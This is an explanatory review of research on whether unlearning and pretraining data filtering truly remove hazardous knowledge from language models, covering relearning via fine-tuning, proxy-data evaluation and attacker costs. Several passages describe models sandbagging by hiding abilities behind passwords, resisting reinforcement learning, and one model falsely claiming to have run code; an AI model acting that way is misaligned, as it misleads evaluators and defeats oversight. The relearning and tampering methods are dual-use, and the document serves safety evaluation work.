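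One collection consists of dated events from the twentieth century. $T$ might include the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and $V$ the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Nobody can work out the second date from the first. If the model answers many questions like the Pac-Man one correctly after training on $T$, it must already have stored the dates. The training has undone the model's general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, so the facts in $V$ come back too.

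The argument rests on a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the model's parameters after its original training, and $U$ the unlearning process. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who inspected the unlearned parameters would learn nothing about which answer was true. Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A model that has lost the fact should have the same parameters, apart from chance variation in training, whichever year is correct.

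They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format does not by itself raise the ratio. Each collection had 785 questions, 628 in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Besides the dated events, Deeb and Roger used general academic questions and a cleaned version of WMDP, a public set of proxy questions for hazardous knowledge. They removed near-duplicates from WMDP so aggressively that fewer than a quarter of the biology and cybersecurity questions remained.

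Three unlearning methods were tested on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, at strengths that left its general performance nearly intact. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case, so most of the supposedly removed information was still in the model. In the academic collection, the four categories used for fine-tuning ($T$) and the one used for testing ($V$) were different subjects, so fine-tuning on facts from some fields could bring back facts from another.

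The recovery rate makes poor recovery look better than it is, because a model that guesses among four options still gets about a quarter of them right. If, hypothetically, the original model scored 60% and the unlearned model scored 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but it would be 80% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores. Without that correction, a model that had lost all the knowledge and was only guessing would still have a recovery rate of 42%. This does not undermine the main finding, but it matters when recovery rates are low.

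### Invented birthdays

Real facts are seldom fully independent. Someone who knows the dates of many events can narrow down the date of another. Deeb and Roger therefore also made up people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on these, and then applied unlearning. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birth years. It scored at most 31.2% on $V$, not far above guessing, so it learned almost nothing about $V$ from $T$.

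The results were very different from those for pretrained knowledge. Recovery stayed high for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal signals when the chosen subject comes up, but fell below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give about 25%, so almost none of the knowledge had come back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallow way that unlearning can reverse. They warn that tests that add facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

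An earlier version of the study reported the opposite result. Retraining seemed to recover the lost facts, but a few names in the list of people appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to replace the duplicates, most of the recovery under those two methods disappeared. Hazardous subjects contain many related facts, and an evaluator who misses the overlap among them could make the same mistake.

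Deeb and Roger also built a harder test in which the model had to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. They stored the birthdays in one half of the network and trained only the other half to conceal them, which guaranteed that the information was still in the model. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of those birthdays brought it back to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays the model had never concealed.

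### Recovery from ordinary text

The facts in $T$ still came from the subject that the model was supposed to forget. Proxy data would be much cheaper if harmless text did the same job. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on ordinary web pages, and the scores on hazardous-knowledge questions returned to about their original level. The results for RMU were:

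| Model | Questions | Original score | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Biology | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | Cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |

If training on hazardous text would have restored exactly the original scores, Zephyr's gain ratio would be 0.99 in biology and 0.97 in cybersecurity. No published experiment on proxy data could do much better. But the starting scores are below chance because the unlearned models often didn't answer. When Zephyr did answer a biology question, it was right 39% of the time. Part of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to answer again, which, like removing refusals, requires no hazardous content.

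Later studies have made the result look less general. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on encyclopedia text stayed well below their original scores in biology and cybersecurity. The unlearning had already trained those models to behave normally on such text, so further training on it may have changed little. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forgotten subject, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. Biology samples also restored cybersecurity knowledge.

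A study of very small networks helps explain how harmless data can work at all. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical rules. In networks this simple, a researcher can read each rule directly from the parameters. The team erased one rule, retrained the network on the other rules only, and checked whether the erased one came back:

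| Method of erasing the rule | Runs in which training on the other rules revived it |
|---|---|
| Running the training in reverse | 46% |
| Subtracting the changes that learning the rule had made | 83% |
| Training another network to copy the original, without the sensitive data | 0% |

The reverse-training and subtraction methods left the parameters almost unchanged. Retraining then moved them back along nearly the same line, even though the data did not contain the erased rule. Kodama and colleagues infer that the rules share some of their encoding, so that improving one repairs the others. The copied network had built a new encoding that did not include the missing rule. It learned that rule fairly quickly when trained on it alone, but did not learn it in the time allowed when trained on all the rules together. Training on only the other rules never restored it, so proxy data had a gain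 ratio of zero in the one case where the knowledge was really gone.

### When a model hides only one ability

The experiments of 2024 mostly used models of seven or eight billion parameters, but later work has confirmed their basic finding in larger ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a blind exercise, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed without a password, and another team had to identify which ones did. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full hidden performance of both, though the second team ran out of time to try it on the hacking puzzles where one of the two underperformed.

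Training on demonstrations of other tasks gave mixed results. One model hid its ability on many tasks, and training it on a single science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 percentage points. The other model hid its ability only on those puzzles. Training it on reasoning or programming tasks barely changed its puzzle score, but training it on one demonstration of a puzzle raised the score by about 35 points.

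This can be reconciled with the finding that training on one subject unlocks others even when each has its own password. In that experiment the model was underperforming in every subject, so any good demonstration required it to change its behaviour. A model that hides only its hacking ability already performs as well as it can on general programming, so training on more programming creates no pressure to change its behaviour on hacking puzzles. Most evaluations with proxy data have this problem, because they train the model on harmless tasks, where it isn't hiding any ability, to measure its ability on a hazardous task, where it might be.

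Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the test task itself, but this is often impossible for weapons work because the demonstrations would be hazardous. They also trained the models not to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the hidden abilities stayed hidden and scores on most tests went down. Earlier studies had more success with anti-refusal training, often using data much closer to the tests. Thinking Machines Lab relied on suppressing refusals when it tested Inkling, and such a test could miss an ability that a model hides by answering badly.

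Supervised fine-tuning was still the most widely used way of recovering hidden abilities in late 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Hofstätter and colleagues had found that activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, failed to reveal hidden abilities, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that an improved form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models. It also reports that steering fitted to one dataset worked on another. Because steering does not change a model's parameters, this is good evidence that the abilities were already present and that fine-tuning had not taught them.

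Reinforcement learning has proved less dependable. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning in biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks.

### How far the results apply to real evaluations

A password lock is probably easier to undo than a natural failure to show an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their strong models to do each task well, so the hidden answers were easy to recover. They expect natural failures to take more examples to fix, and think their results are less informative about accidental underperformance than about deliberate hiding. Their toy task supports this, because models that learned the lock from the start were harder to unlock, though they still needed few demonstrations.

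Natural gaps are also often partial. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* suggests that when a model already weakly links a medical term to its code, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen the link. The training then partly reveals the fact and partly teaches it. Locking and unlearning experiments avoid this mixture because the researcher knows that the model had the full ability.

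Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from natural cases in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. The team fine-tuned the model on examples of this behaviour while allowing only 5% of the trainable parameters to change, and the behaviour reached 64% of the level produced by unrestricted fine-tuning. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model. Under unrestricted fine-tuning, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference between them disappeared.

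Kane and colleagues also tested seven models with planted behaviours, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. These models still learned from the examples faster than an ordinary model did. This is encouraging for proxy data, but the study concerns tendencies rather than knowledge. Nearly any language model can write an angry sentence if it is inclined to, but it cannot supply a technical fact it has never learned.

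A failed attempt to recover knowledge does not show that the knowledge is absent. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an edit suppressed a secret stored in a small model. One step of training on the secret itself brought it back, but fifty steps on background text from the same domain did not, even though a separate measurement of the model's internal signals could still detect the secret perfectly. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own method has a similar limit, because retraining on $T$ might leave $V$ hidden if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network.

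A rising score can also mislead. Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, by 10 percentage points in one case. For the model that hid its hacking ability, the demonstration added about 35 points, whereas the password added only 13. Some unlearning methods damage a model's general ability so badly that retraining mostly restores that ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose score on the forgotten subject rose by 17 points after retraining, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. An evaluator could detect this by testing the model on general questions before and after retraining.

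The split into $T$ and $V$ controls for relearning better than any of the other designs, and an evaluator could use it on a real model with a collection of independent hazardous facts. The evaluator would need to hold some target data, though less than an attacker would want. The split does not work for skills. Deeb and Roger note that nobody can divide programming into independent pieces, and the same is true of planning an experiment or working through a computer network. An evaluator cannot easily tell whether practice on harmless tasks has revealed such a skill or improved it.

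Even a perfect method of recovering hidden knowledge would give an evaluator only part of what they need to know about an open-weight model. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their locked models test whether fine-tuning finds abilities that some prompt could also have reached, and that further training can add others. If OpenAI's filter kept hazardous biology out of gpt-oss, that model is more like Kodama and colleagues' copied network than a locked model. The copied network did not recover the missing rule from the other rules, and learned it only when trained on that rule alone.

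## Whether subject matter or form makes training data close to the target

Evaluators usually choose proxy data by subject, assuming that data on a neighbouring subject will work better than data on a distant one. Researchers can test this assumption on unlearned models by varying the subject of the retraining data and measuring how much forgotten knowledge comes back. Some of these experiments suggest that the form of the data (how its questions and sentences are built) can matter more than its subject.

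### BLUR's ranking by topic

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, gave the name benign relearning to the return of forgotten knowledge after training on harmless data. The same group then built BLUR, a benchmark that tests whether this effect depends on topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, sorted retraining text into three levels of relevance and kept the answers to the test questions out of all of it. Their score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the retrained model's answer. These are the results for models that had unlearned by running the training in reverse:

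| Forgotten knowledge | Before retraining | Text close in topic | Text at middle distance | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 (Harry himself) | 0.35 (wizards and magic) | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.12 | 0.31 (related to the hazardous questions) | 0.17 (college biology) | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 (films and celebrities) | 0.27 (car brands) | 0.16 |

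On the hazardous-knowledge questions, college biology produced only 24% as much improvement as the closer text. An evaluator who took this at face value would expect general biology to be poor proxy data for hazardous biology. The results for famous people fit the pattern less well, since text about car brands produced 89% as much improvement as text about films and celebrities, and slightly more under another unlearning method. Hu and colleagues wrote only that recovery "seems to be correlated with the relevance of the relearn text".

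### The same comparison with equal training

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with BLUR's comparison. BLUR trained the model for one full pass on each set, so larger sets gave the model more updates. BLUR also measured recovery at a fixed point, although it rises and falls during training. On the hazardous-knowledge questions, college biology overtook the closer text after two training steps, but BLUR's score ranked it lower.

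Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of training steps for every set, scored the model after each step and kept the highest score. Most of the advantage of a closer topic disappeared. In many cases the middle set did nearly as well as the close one, and for Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as both.

Keeping the highest score makes sense for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker can use whichever version of the model works best. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a later study of relearning, describes keeping the highest score as the usual practice. But the highest of several noisy scores is biased upwards, and the bias is larger for a set whose scores vary more. This bias may have erased some of the topic advantage. Choosing the best version on one group of questions and scoring it on another would remove the bias.

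### Same people or same question format

To test form directly, Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a model that had learned the whole collection, made it forget ten of the authors, and checked whether it could still give those authors' full names. Then they retrained it on one of two sets:

- The same-people set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what genre they wrote in.
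- The same-format set asked for full names in nearly the same words as the test, but for authors the model had not had to forget.

They measured similarity of form with the edit distance $d(s_1, s_2)$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of a string. Turning "born in Paris" into "born in Tunis" takes three substitutions in 13 characters, so the similarity is $1 - 3/13$, or about 0.77, even though the cities are unrelated. Yoon and colleagues averaged this score over all pairs of sentences from the retraining set and the test, and checked it against two grammatical measures:

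| | Same people | Same format |
|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance similarity to the test | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Similarity in the sequence of word classes | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Similarity in grammatical structure | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Best recovery of the forgotten names | 0% | 80% |

The same-people set recovered nothing in this run, although its questions contained the names that the model had to produce. The same-format set recovered more under all three unlearning methods, and under one of them it restored every name. As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave both sets to a model that had never learned the ten authors, and it recovered no names from either. The same-format set therefore brought back names that the unlearned model still stored, rather than supplying them itself.

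Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is ...") and left the names largely intact. When they supplied those opening words, the unlearned model completed the sentence with the right name about 90% of the time. They also reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the same-format set from 0.45 to 0.22. After enough unlearning, that set no longer brought the names back.

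But the two sets also differ in task. In the same-people set, the model is given a name and has to supply a fact, while the test requires it to supply a name from facts. Language models often fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned it. What Yoon and colleagues call syntax may therefore include the task itself. They could separate the effect of wording from that of the task with a third set, worded completely differently, in which the model has to name other authors.

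Deeb and Roger's training and test facts shared a multiple-choice format, which may partly explain why training on facts from some academic subjects brought back facts from others. But form cannot explain every earlier result, because Doshi and Stickland restored biology scores by training on ordinary web pages, which shared neither the subject nor the format of the questions.

### Knowledge from pretraining

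Yoon and colleagues also tested knowledge a model had picked up in pretraining. They made Llama-2-7b forget Harry Potter and tested it on ten trivia questions. Training it on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages fully or partly answered five of the questions. Training it on similarly worded questions and answers about other fictional worlds, such as one on Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised scores above their original level.

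Scores above the original model's suggest that the training did more than restore lost facts. Another language model graded how well each response answered the question, and training on trivia questions could raise those grades without restoring any knowledge. Training the original model on the same trivia questions would have shown how much of the gain came from practice at answering questions.

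Their other pretraining experiment compared two sets of data for retraining a model that had been made to forget an article about two enzymes. One set resembled the article's sentences and the other resembled the test questions, and neither contained the answers. The article-like set restored almost all the lost performance, and the question-like set restored much less. METR had advised OpenAI to train on data more like one of its tests, but this result suggests that resembling the test may be less useful than resembling the text from which the model first learned the information. The article-like set also kept some of the article's technical terms, so its subject matter may have contributed to the recovery.

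### Limits of the case for form

The clearest results come from invented biographies taught to two small models, Llama-2-7b and Phi-1.5B, through fine-tuning. The tests covered at most ten unlearned authors, so each one changes the recovery rate by about ten percentage points. Fine-tuned knowledge also seems easier to remove than pretrained knowledge, as Deeb and Roger's results with invented birthdays suggested. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in models that handle images and text. Under the same unlearning procedure, performance on fine-tuned knowledge collapsed almost immediately, while performance on pretrained knowledge declined slowly.

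A newer benchmark, from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to keep considering subject matter. It measures closeness in meaning, form and vocabulary separately. For a model that has to forget the Challenger disaster, a question about the shuttle's first flight is close in meaning. A question about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres is close in form to one about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A question about the depth of Challenger Deep is close only in vocabulary, because it shares the word "Challenger".

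In one comparison of six unlearning methods, accuracy on the questions closest in meaning to the unlearned material fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%. Accuracy on questions that shared only its form started at 36% and ended between 6% and 36%. Forgetting therefore spread more through subject than through form. If retraining reverses the changes that unlearning made, as Kodama and colleagues saw in very small networks, data on the same subject should also help recovery. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how related text could help recovery, though only for knowledge added by fine-tuning.

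### Similarity and gains in ordinary fine-tuning

Similarity of subject is also a weak guide to test performance when nobody has disguised the data. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned more than 1,000 models on ten datasets covering general tasks, programming, mathematics and language. The correlation between a dataset's similarity in meaning to a test and the average gain was 0.112, which was not statistically significant and would account for only about 1% of the variation. An earlier study of pretraining data, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023), found that three measures of similarity did not track scores on common benchmarks.

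Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was a better guide. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Harada and colleagues found larger gains from data that the model already predicted well. An evaluator could calculate this for candidate proxy data without handling anything hazardous. But easily predicted text probably works by bringing out what a model already knows, so low perplexity may be a poor guide to data that teaches something new. Subject had some effect as well, since mathematics data helped most on mathematics and programming data on programming. A similarity score for whole datasets may be too coarse to register this.

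### Bringing out knowledge and teaching it

Form seems to matter most when a model already has the ability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Correct solutions raised its average score from 56.7% to 66.3%. Solutions with wrong final answers raised it to 63.1%, two thirds of that gain. Correct solutions with their steps shuffled left it at 56.1%. Content still mattered up to a point, because replacing every digit with a random one cut the score to 2.7%.

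Form also affects how well a model learns new facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 models on new facts. The models recalled more when the training format matched the test, and they generally learned better from questions and answers than from articles containing the same facts. But every training set contained the facts, and the right format helps little without them. *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of structural engineering problems, trained a model on data with the correct format but shuffled answers, and the model's score stayed close to where it started.

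These results suggest that the form of the training data matters more than its subject when the model already contains the relevant knowledge. Subject matters more when the model has to learn that knowledge, because data on another subject is unlikely to include it. If so, fine-tuning on well-formatted harmless data could elicit nearly all the knowledge of a hazardous field that a model like gpt-oss already contains, and still show little about what the model could learn from the documents its developer filtered out.

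This remains an inference from separate experiments. Testing it would take two small models with identical pretraining, except that one never sees a chosen harmless field. The field should have principles that help with new problems, because learning one unrelated fact doesn't help a model answer questions about another. Researchers would then make the model that saw the field hide its knowledge of it, and train copies of both models on four datasets, one for each combination of same or different subject and same or different form as the target. Each copy would get the same amount of training, and a fifth dataset with shuffled answers would serve as a control. Researchers should also test in several formats, since *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that a model may answer a question correctly in one format and fail it in another.

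Saved copies from different stages of pretraining would be a cheaper substitute for the two models, but the comparison would be less controlled. *How2Everything* (2026) used such copies to study how well models write instructions. Reinforcement learning raised scores by about 4 points for a copy 10% of the way through pretraining and by about 20 points for the finished one, so the gain depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

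Let $S_{ab}$ be the score after training, with $a = 1$ for the same subject, $b = 1$ for the same form, and 0 otherwise. The average effects are

$$\text{Form effect} = \frac{(S_{11} + S_{01}) - (S_{10} + S_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{Subject effect} = \frac{(S_{11} + S_{10}) - (S_{01} + S_{00})}{2}$$

If the inference is right, form should matter more than subject in the model that hides its knowledge, and subject should matter more in the model that never had it. If subject mattered more in both models, evaluators would be right to choose proxy data mainly by subject. If form did, they could get more from harmless data by changing its format than by choosing subjects closer to the hazardous field.

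## A language model pretrained without biothreat texts

The cleanest way to study missing knowledge is to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on a field. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared language models pretrained with and without documents on biology related to biological threats, to test whether removing these documents makes an open-weight model harder to retrain for harm. Their results also bear on proxy data, because they gave both kinds of model the same further training.

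### The filter and its cost

The models all have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The original model was trained on unfiltered data. The team stopped its training at a modest level of ability, when it could answer about half the biology questions in WMDP, the public set of proxy questions that Deeb and Roger also used.

The filter has two stages. A word search first flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and more than 90% of documents pass. A small language model then checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. The "strong filter" skips this check and discards everything flagged, which came to 8% or 9% of documents. The "weak filter" uses the check only in the last part of pretraining, where it removed about 5%. Running both stages on all the data took the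 most computing of any option, 0.83% of the amount used to train the model.

In one trial, the word search caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The strong filter thus also removed a lot of ordinary biology and medicine, so the models' training data differs in more than hazardous text.

### Why the team used a fill-in test

WMDP's biology questions offer four answers each, so random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three other language models the answers without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team dropped those 405 questions from its multiple-choice test.

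It also made a fill-in version, known as a cloze test, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. For each answer $a$ to a question $q$, the evaluator measures how probable the model finds that text, adjusts for its length $|a|$, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{|a|} \log p(a \mid q)$$

The models scored as follows before any fine-tuning:

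| Test | Original model | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Fill-in | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strong-filter model kept more than half of the original model's margin over guessing on the multiple-choice test, but none of it on the fill-in test. Much of the remaining multiple-choice margin was probably skill at eliminating wrong answers, so an evaluator with only those scores would have underestimated the filter's effect.

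In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite threat-related papers to contain false information, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models harder to retrain. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores. False papers should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the training made the models more attuned to biology and better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. Harmless biology data could raise a score in the same way, and an evaluator might mistake the rise for a gain in capability.

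### Further training on related papers

The team then fine-tuned the models on two passes through about 24,000 threat-related scientific papers, totaling 305 million tokens. The collection includes papers that WMDP's creators had used as sources for questions. For this test, the papers are target data, although both the papers and the test are harmless substitutes for real weapons knowledge.

Even with this advantage, the filtered models caught up slowly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that recovering the lost performance took up to the full 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal signals when a chosen subject comes up, and found that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than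 ten times as long.

The retraining curves also differ in shape. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used either unlearning or data filtering to remove medical knowledge from small language models. The unlearned models regained much of their lost performance in the first few steps of retraining, while the filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect if they had to learn the material rather than just stop suppressing it.

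In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) gave the original model and the strong-filter model the same shorter training run on WMDP biology questions, then tested both on held-out ones. The original model answered 60.0% correctly and the strong-filter model 45.3%.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. In another check, the team trained on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word search flagged. The original model gained 2.1 points on the multiple-choice test and the weak-filter model gained 2.0, leaving a gap of nearly ten points. Practice with the format helped both models equally but did not make up for the missing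 knowledge.

### A gain ratio belongs to one model

With encyclopedia text as the proxy data, the gain ratio would be high for the model with circuit breaking and about zero for the filtered models. The fine-tuning data and the test are the same in both cases, and only the models' earlier training differs. An evaluator therefore can't apply a ratio measured on one model to another without knowing what each learned in pretraining.

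A simple calculation shows how far the ratio can move. Suppose a model has stored a share $s$ of the facts on a test but at first reveals none of them. Either kind of training brings out everything it has stored. Target data also teaches a share $q$ of the facts it lacks, while proxy data teaches none of them. Leaving guessing aside, the gain ratio is

$$G = \frac{s}{s + q(1-s)}$$

Let $q$ be one half. A model that has stored 80% of the facts reaches 80% with proxy data and 90% with target data, a ratio of 0.89. A model that has stored 10% reaches 10% and 55%, a ratio of 0.18. Proxy data therefore underestimates capability most for the models that look safest. If the danger threshold is 40%, a test with proxy data correctly flags the first model but misses the second.

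Filtering makes this mistake more likely because the developer and the evaluator tend to leave out the same documents for the same reason, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A low score then shows mainly that the filter worked. A developer that kept the removed documents could check for the mistake by training the model on them, much as O'Brien's team did with public papers.

O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier arguments that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks a harmful ability, and could therefore support an inability claim. The encyclopedia result suggests that such a claim needs a condition. Resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated text shows that the knowledge is probably not hidden in the model, but someone with the relevant papers may still be able to add it.

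The calculation assumes that harmless data teaches none of the missing facts, which may be too strict for large models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. Language models can sometimes infer a general fact from scattered pieces of information. If that becomes easier with scale, proxy data would work better on larger filtered models, and filtering would protect less.

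### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model can use a fact from its prompt even if it did not learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the summaries of threat-related papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with summaries in the prompt.

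The team points out that anyone able to give a model the right document could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. But finding and understanding the right document takes expertise. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether large models also search a field better when they have knowledge of it.

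Web browsing can therefore hide the effect of a filter on any test whose answers are public. Tests with browsing are useful for judging what an attacker with an internet connection could do, and browsing was one of the main sources of gpt-oss's gains in biology. But a browser can't retrieve secret documents. An attacker who has such documents could paste them into the prompt without training the model, and an evaluator who lacks them would underestimate the model's resulting capability, just as with fine-tuning.

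There are also limits to how far the findings generalise. The models handled only text, were not trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. Stronger attacks than the team's might recover more of the filtered knowledge. Filtering seems to do little against tendencies such as writing abusive text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works only for precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents.

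### Filtering and larger models

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is "not a very large amount". Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost an attacker with a suitable dataset less than $100 in computing. Prices are also falling. At an illustrative rate of two thirds a year, a barrier that costs $10,000 to overcome today would cost about $370 in three years.

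The case for lasting protection therefore depends on resistance growing with model size, or on the data being hard to get. Rathi and Radford found some evidence that resistance grows. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a proxy for a hazardous subject, and measured how much compute an unfiltered model needed to match each filtered one on medical text. When they removed whole documents, the largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens, it did no better than one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

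Maiwald and colleagues saw a similar pattern after removing viral proteins from the training data of protein models. Scaling up a filtered model brought only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins.

A model that starts further behind does not necessarily take longer to catch up. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn medicine, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. Part of the disagreement comes from how much data the models were pretrained on. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, which lowers the share even if recovery takes the same number of tokens. Maiwald's team gave every model about 315 billion tokens.

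Larger protein models also needed more tokens, though the requirement may have levelled off between the two largest. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the published compute figures imply roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens at 150 million parameters, 1.1 billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. Recovery at the largest size still cost no more than about $80.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found no such rise for language models. After document filtering, their smallest model needed 130,000 tokens to match an unfiltered model's prediction error on medical articles, and a model nine times larger needed 100,000. Larger models use more computation per token, so the total computation still rose about sevenfold, but 100,000 tokens is only about the length of a novel.

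Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, got a far higher figure when they filtered biology out of an encyclopedia. Their models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to recover, depending on the filter, against 13 million for a model that had undergone unlearning. The four studies give very different amounts:

| Study | Parameters | What had to recover | Tokens needed after filtering |
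|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Prediction error on medical articles | 0.1 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Prediction error on biology articles | 85–92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Score on threat-related questions | Up to 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (protein model) | Prediction error on viral proteins | 800–1,300 million |

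Model size does not explain this spread. The studies removed different subjects, used different filters and set different performance targets. A model can lower its prediction error on medical articles partly by learning their style, whereas the fill-in questions require specific facts. The low figure from *DETER* may therefore reflect the model learning style more than medical knowledge. Nobody can yet extrapolate from these numbers to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

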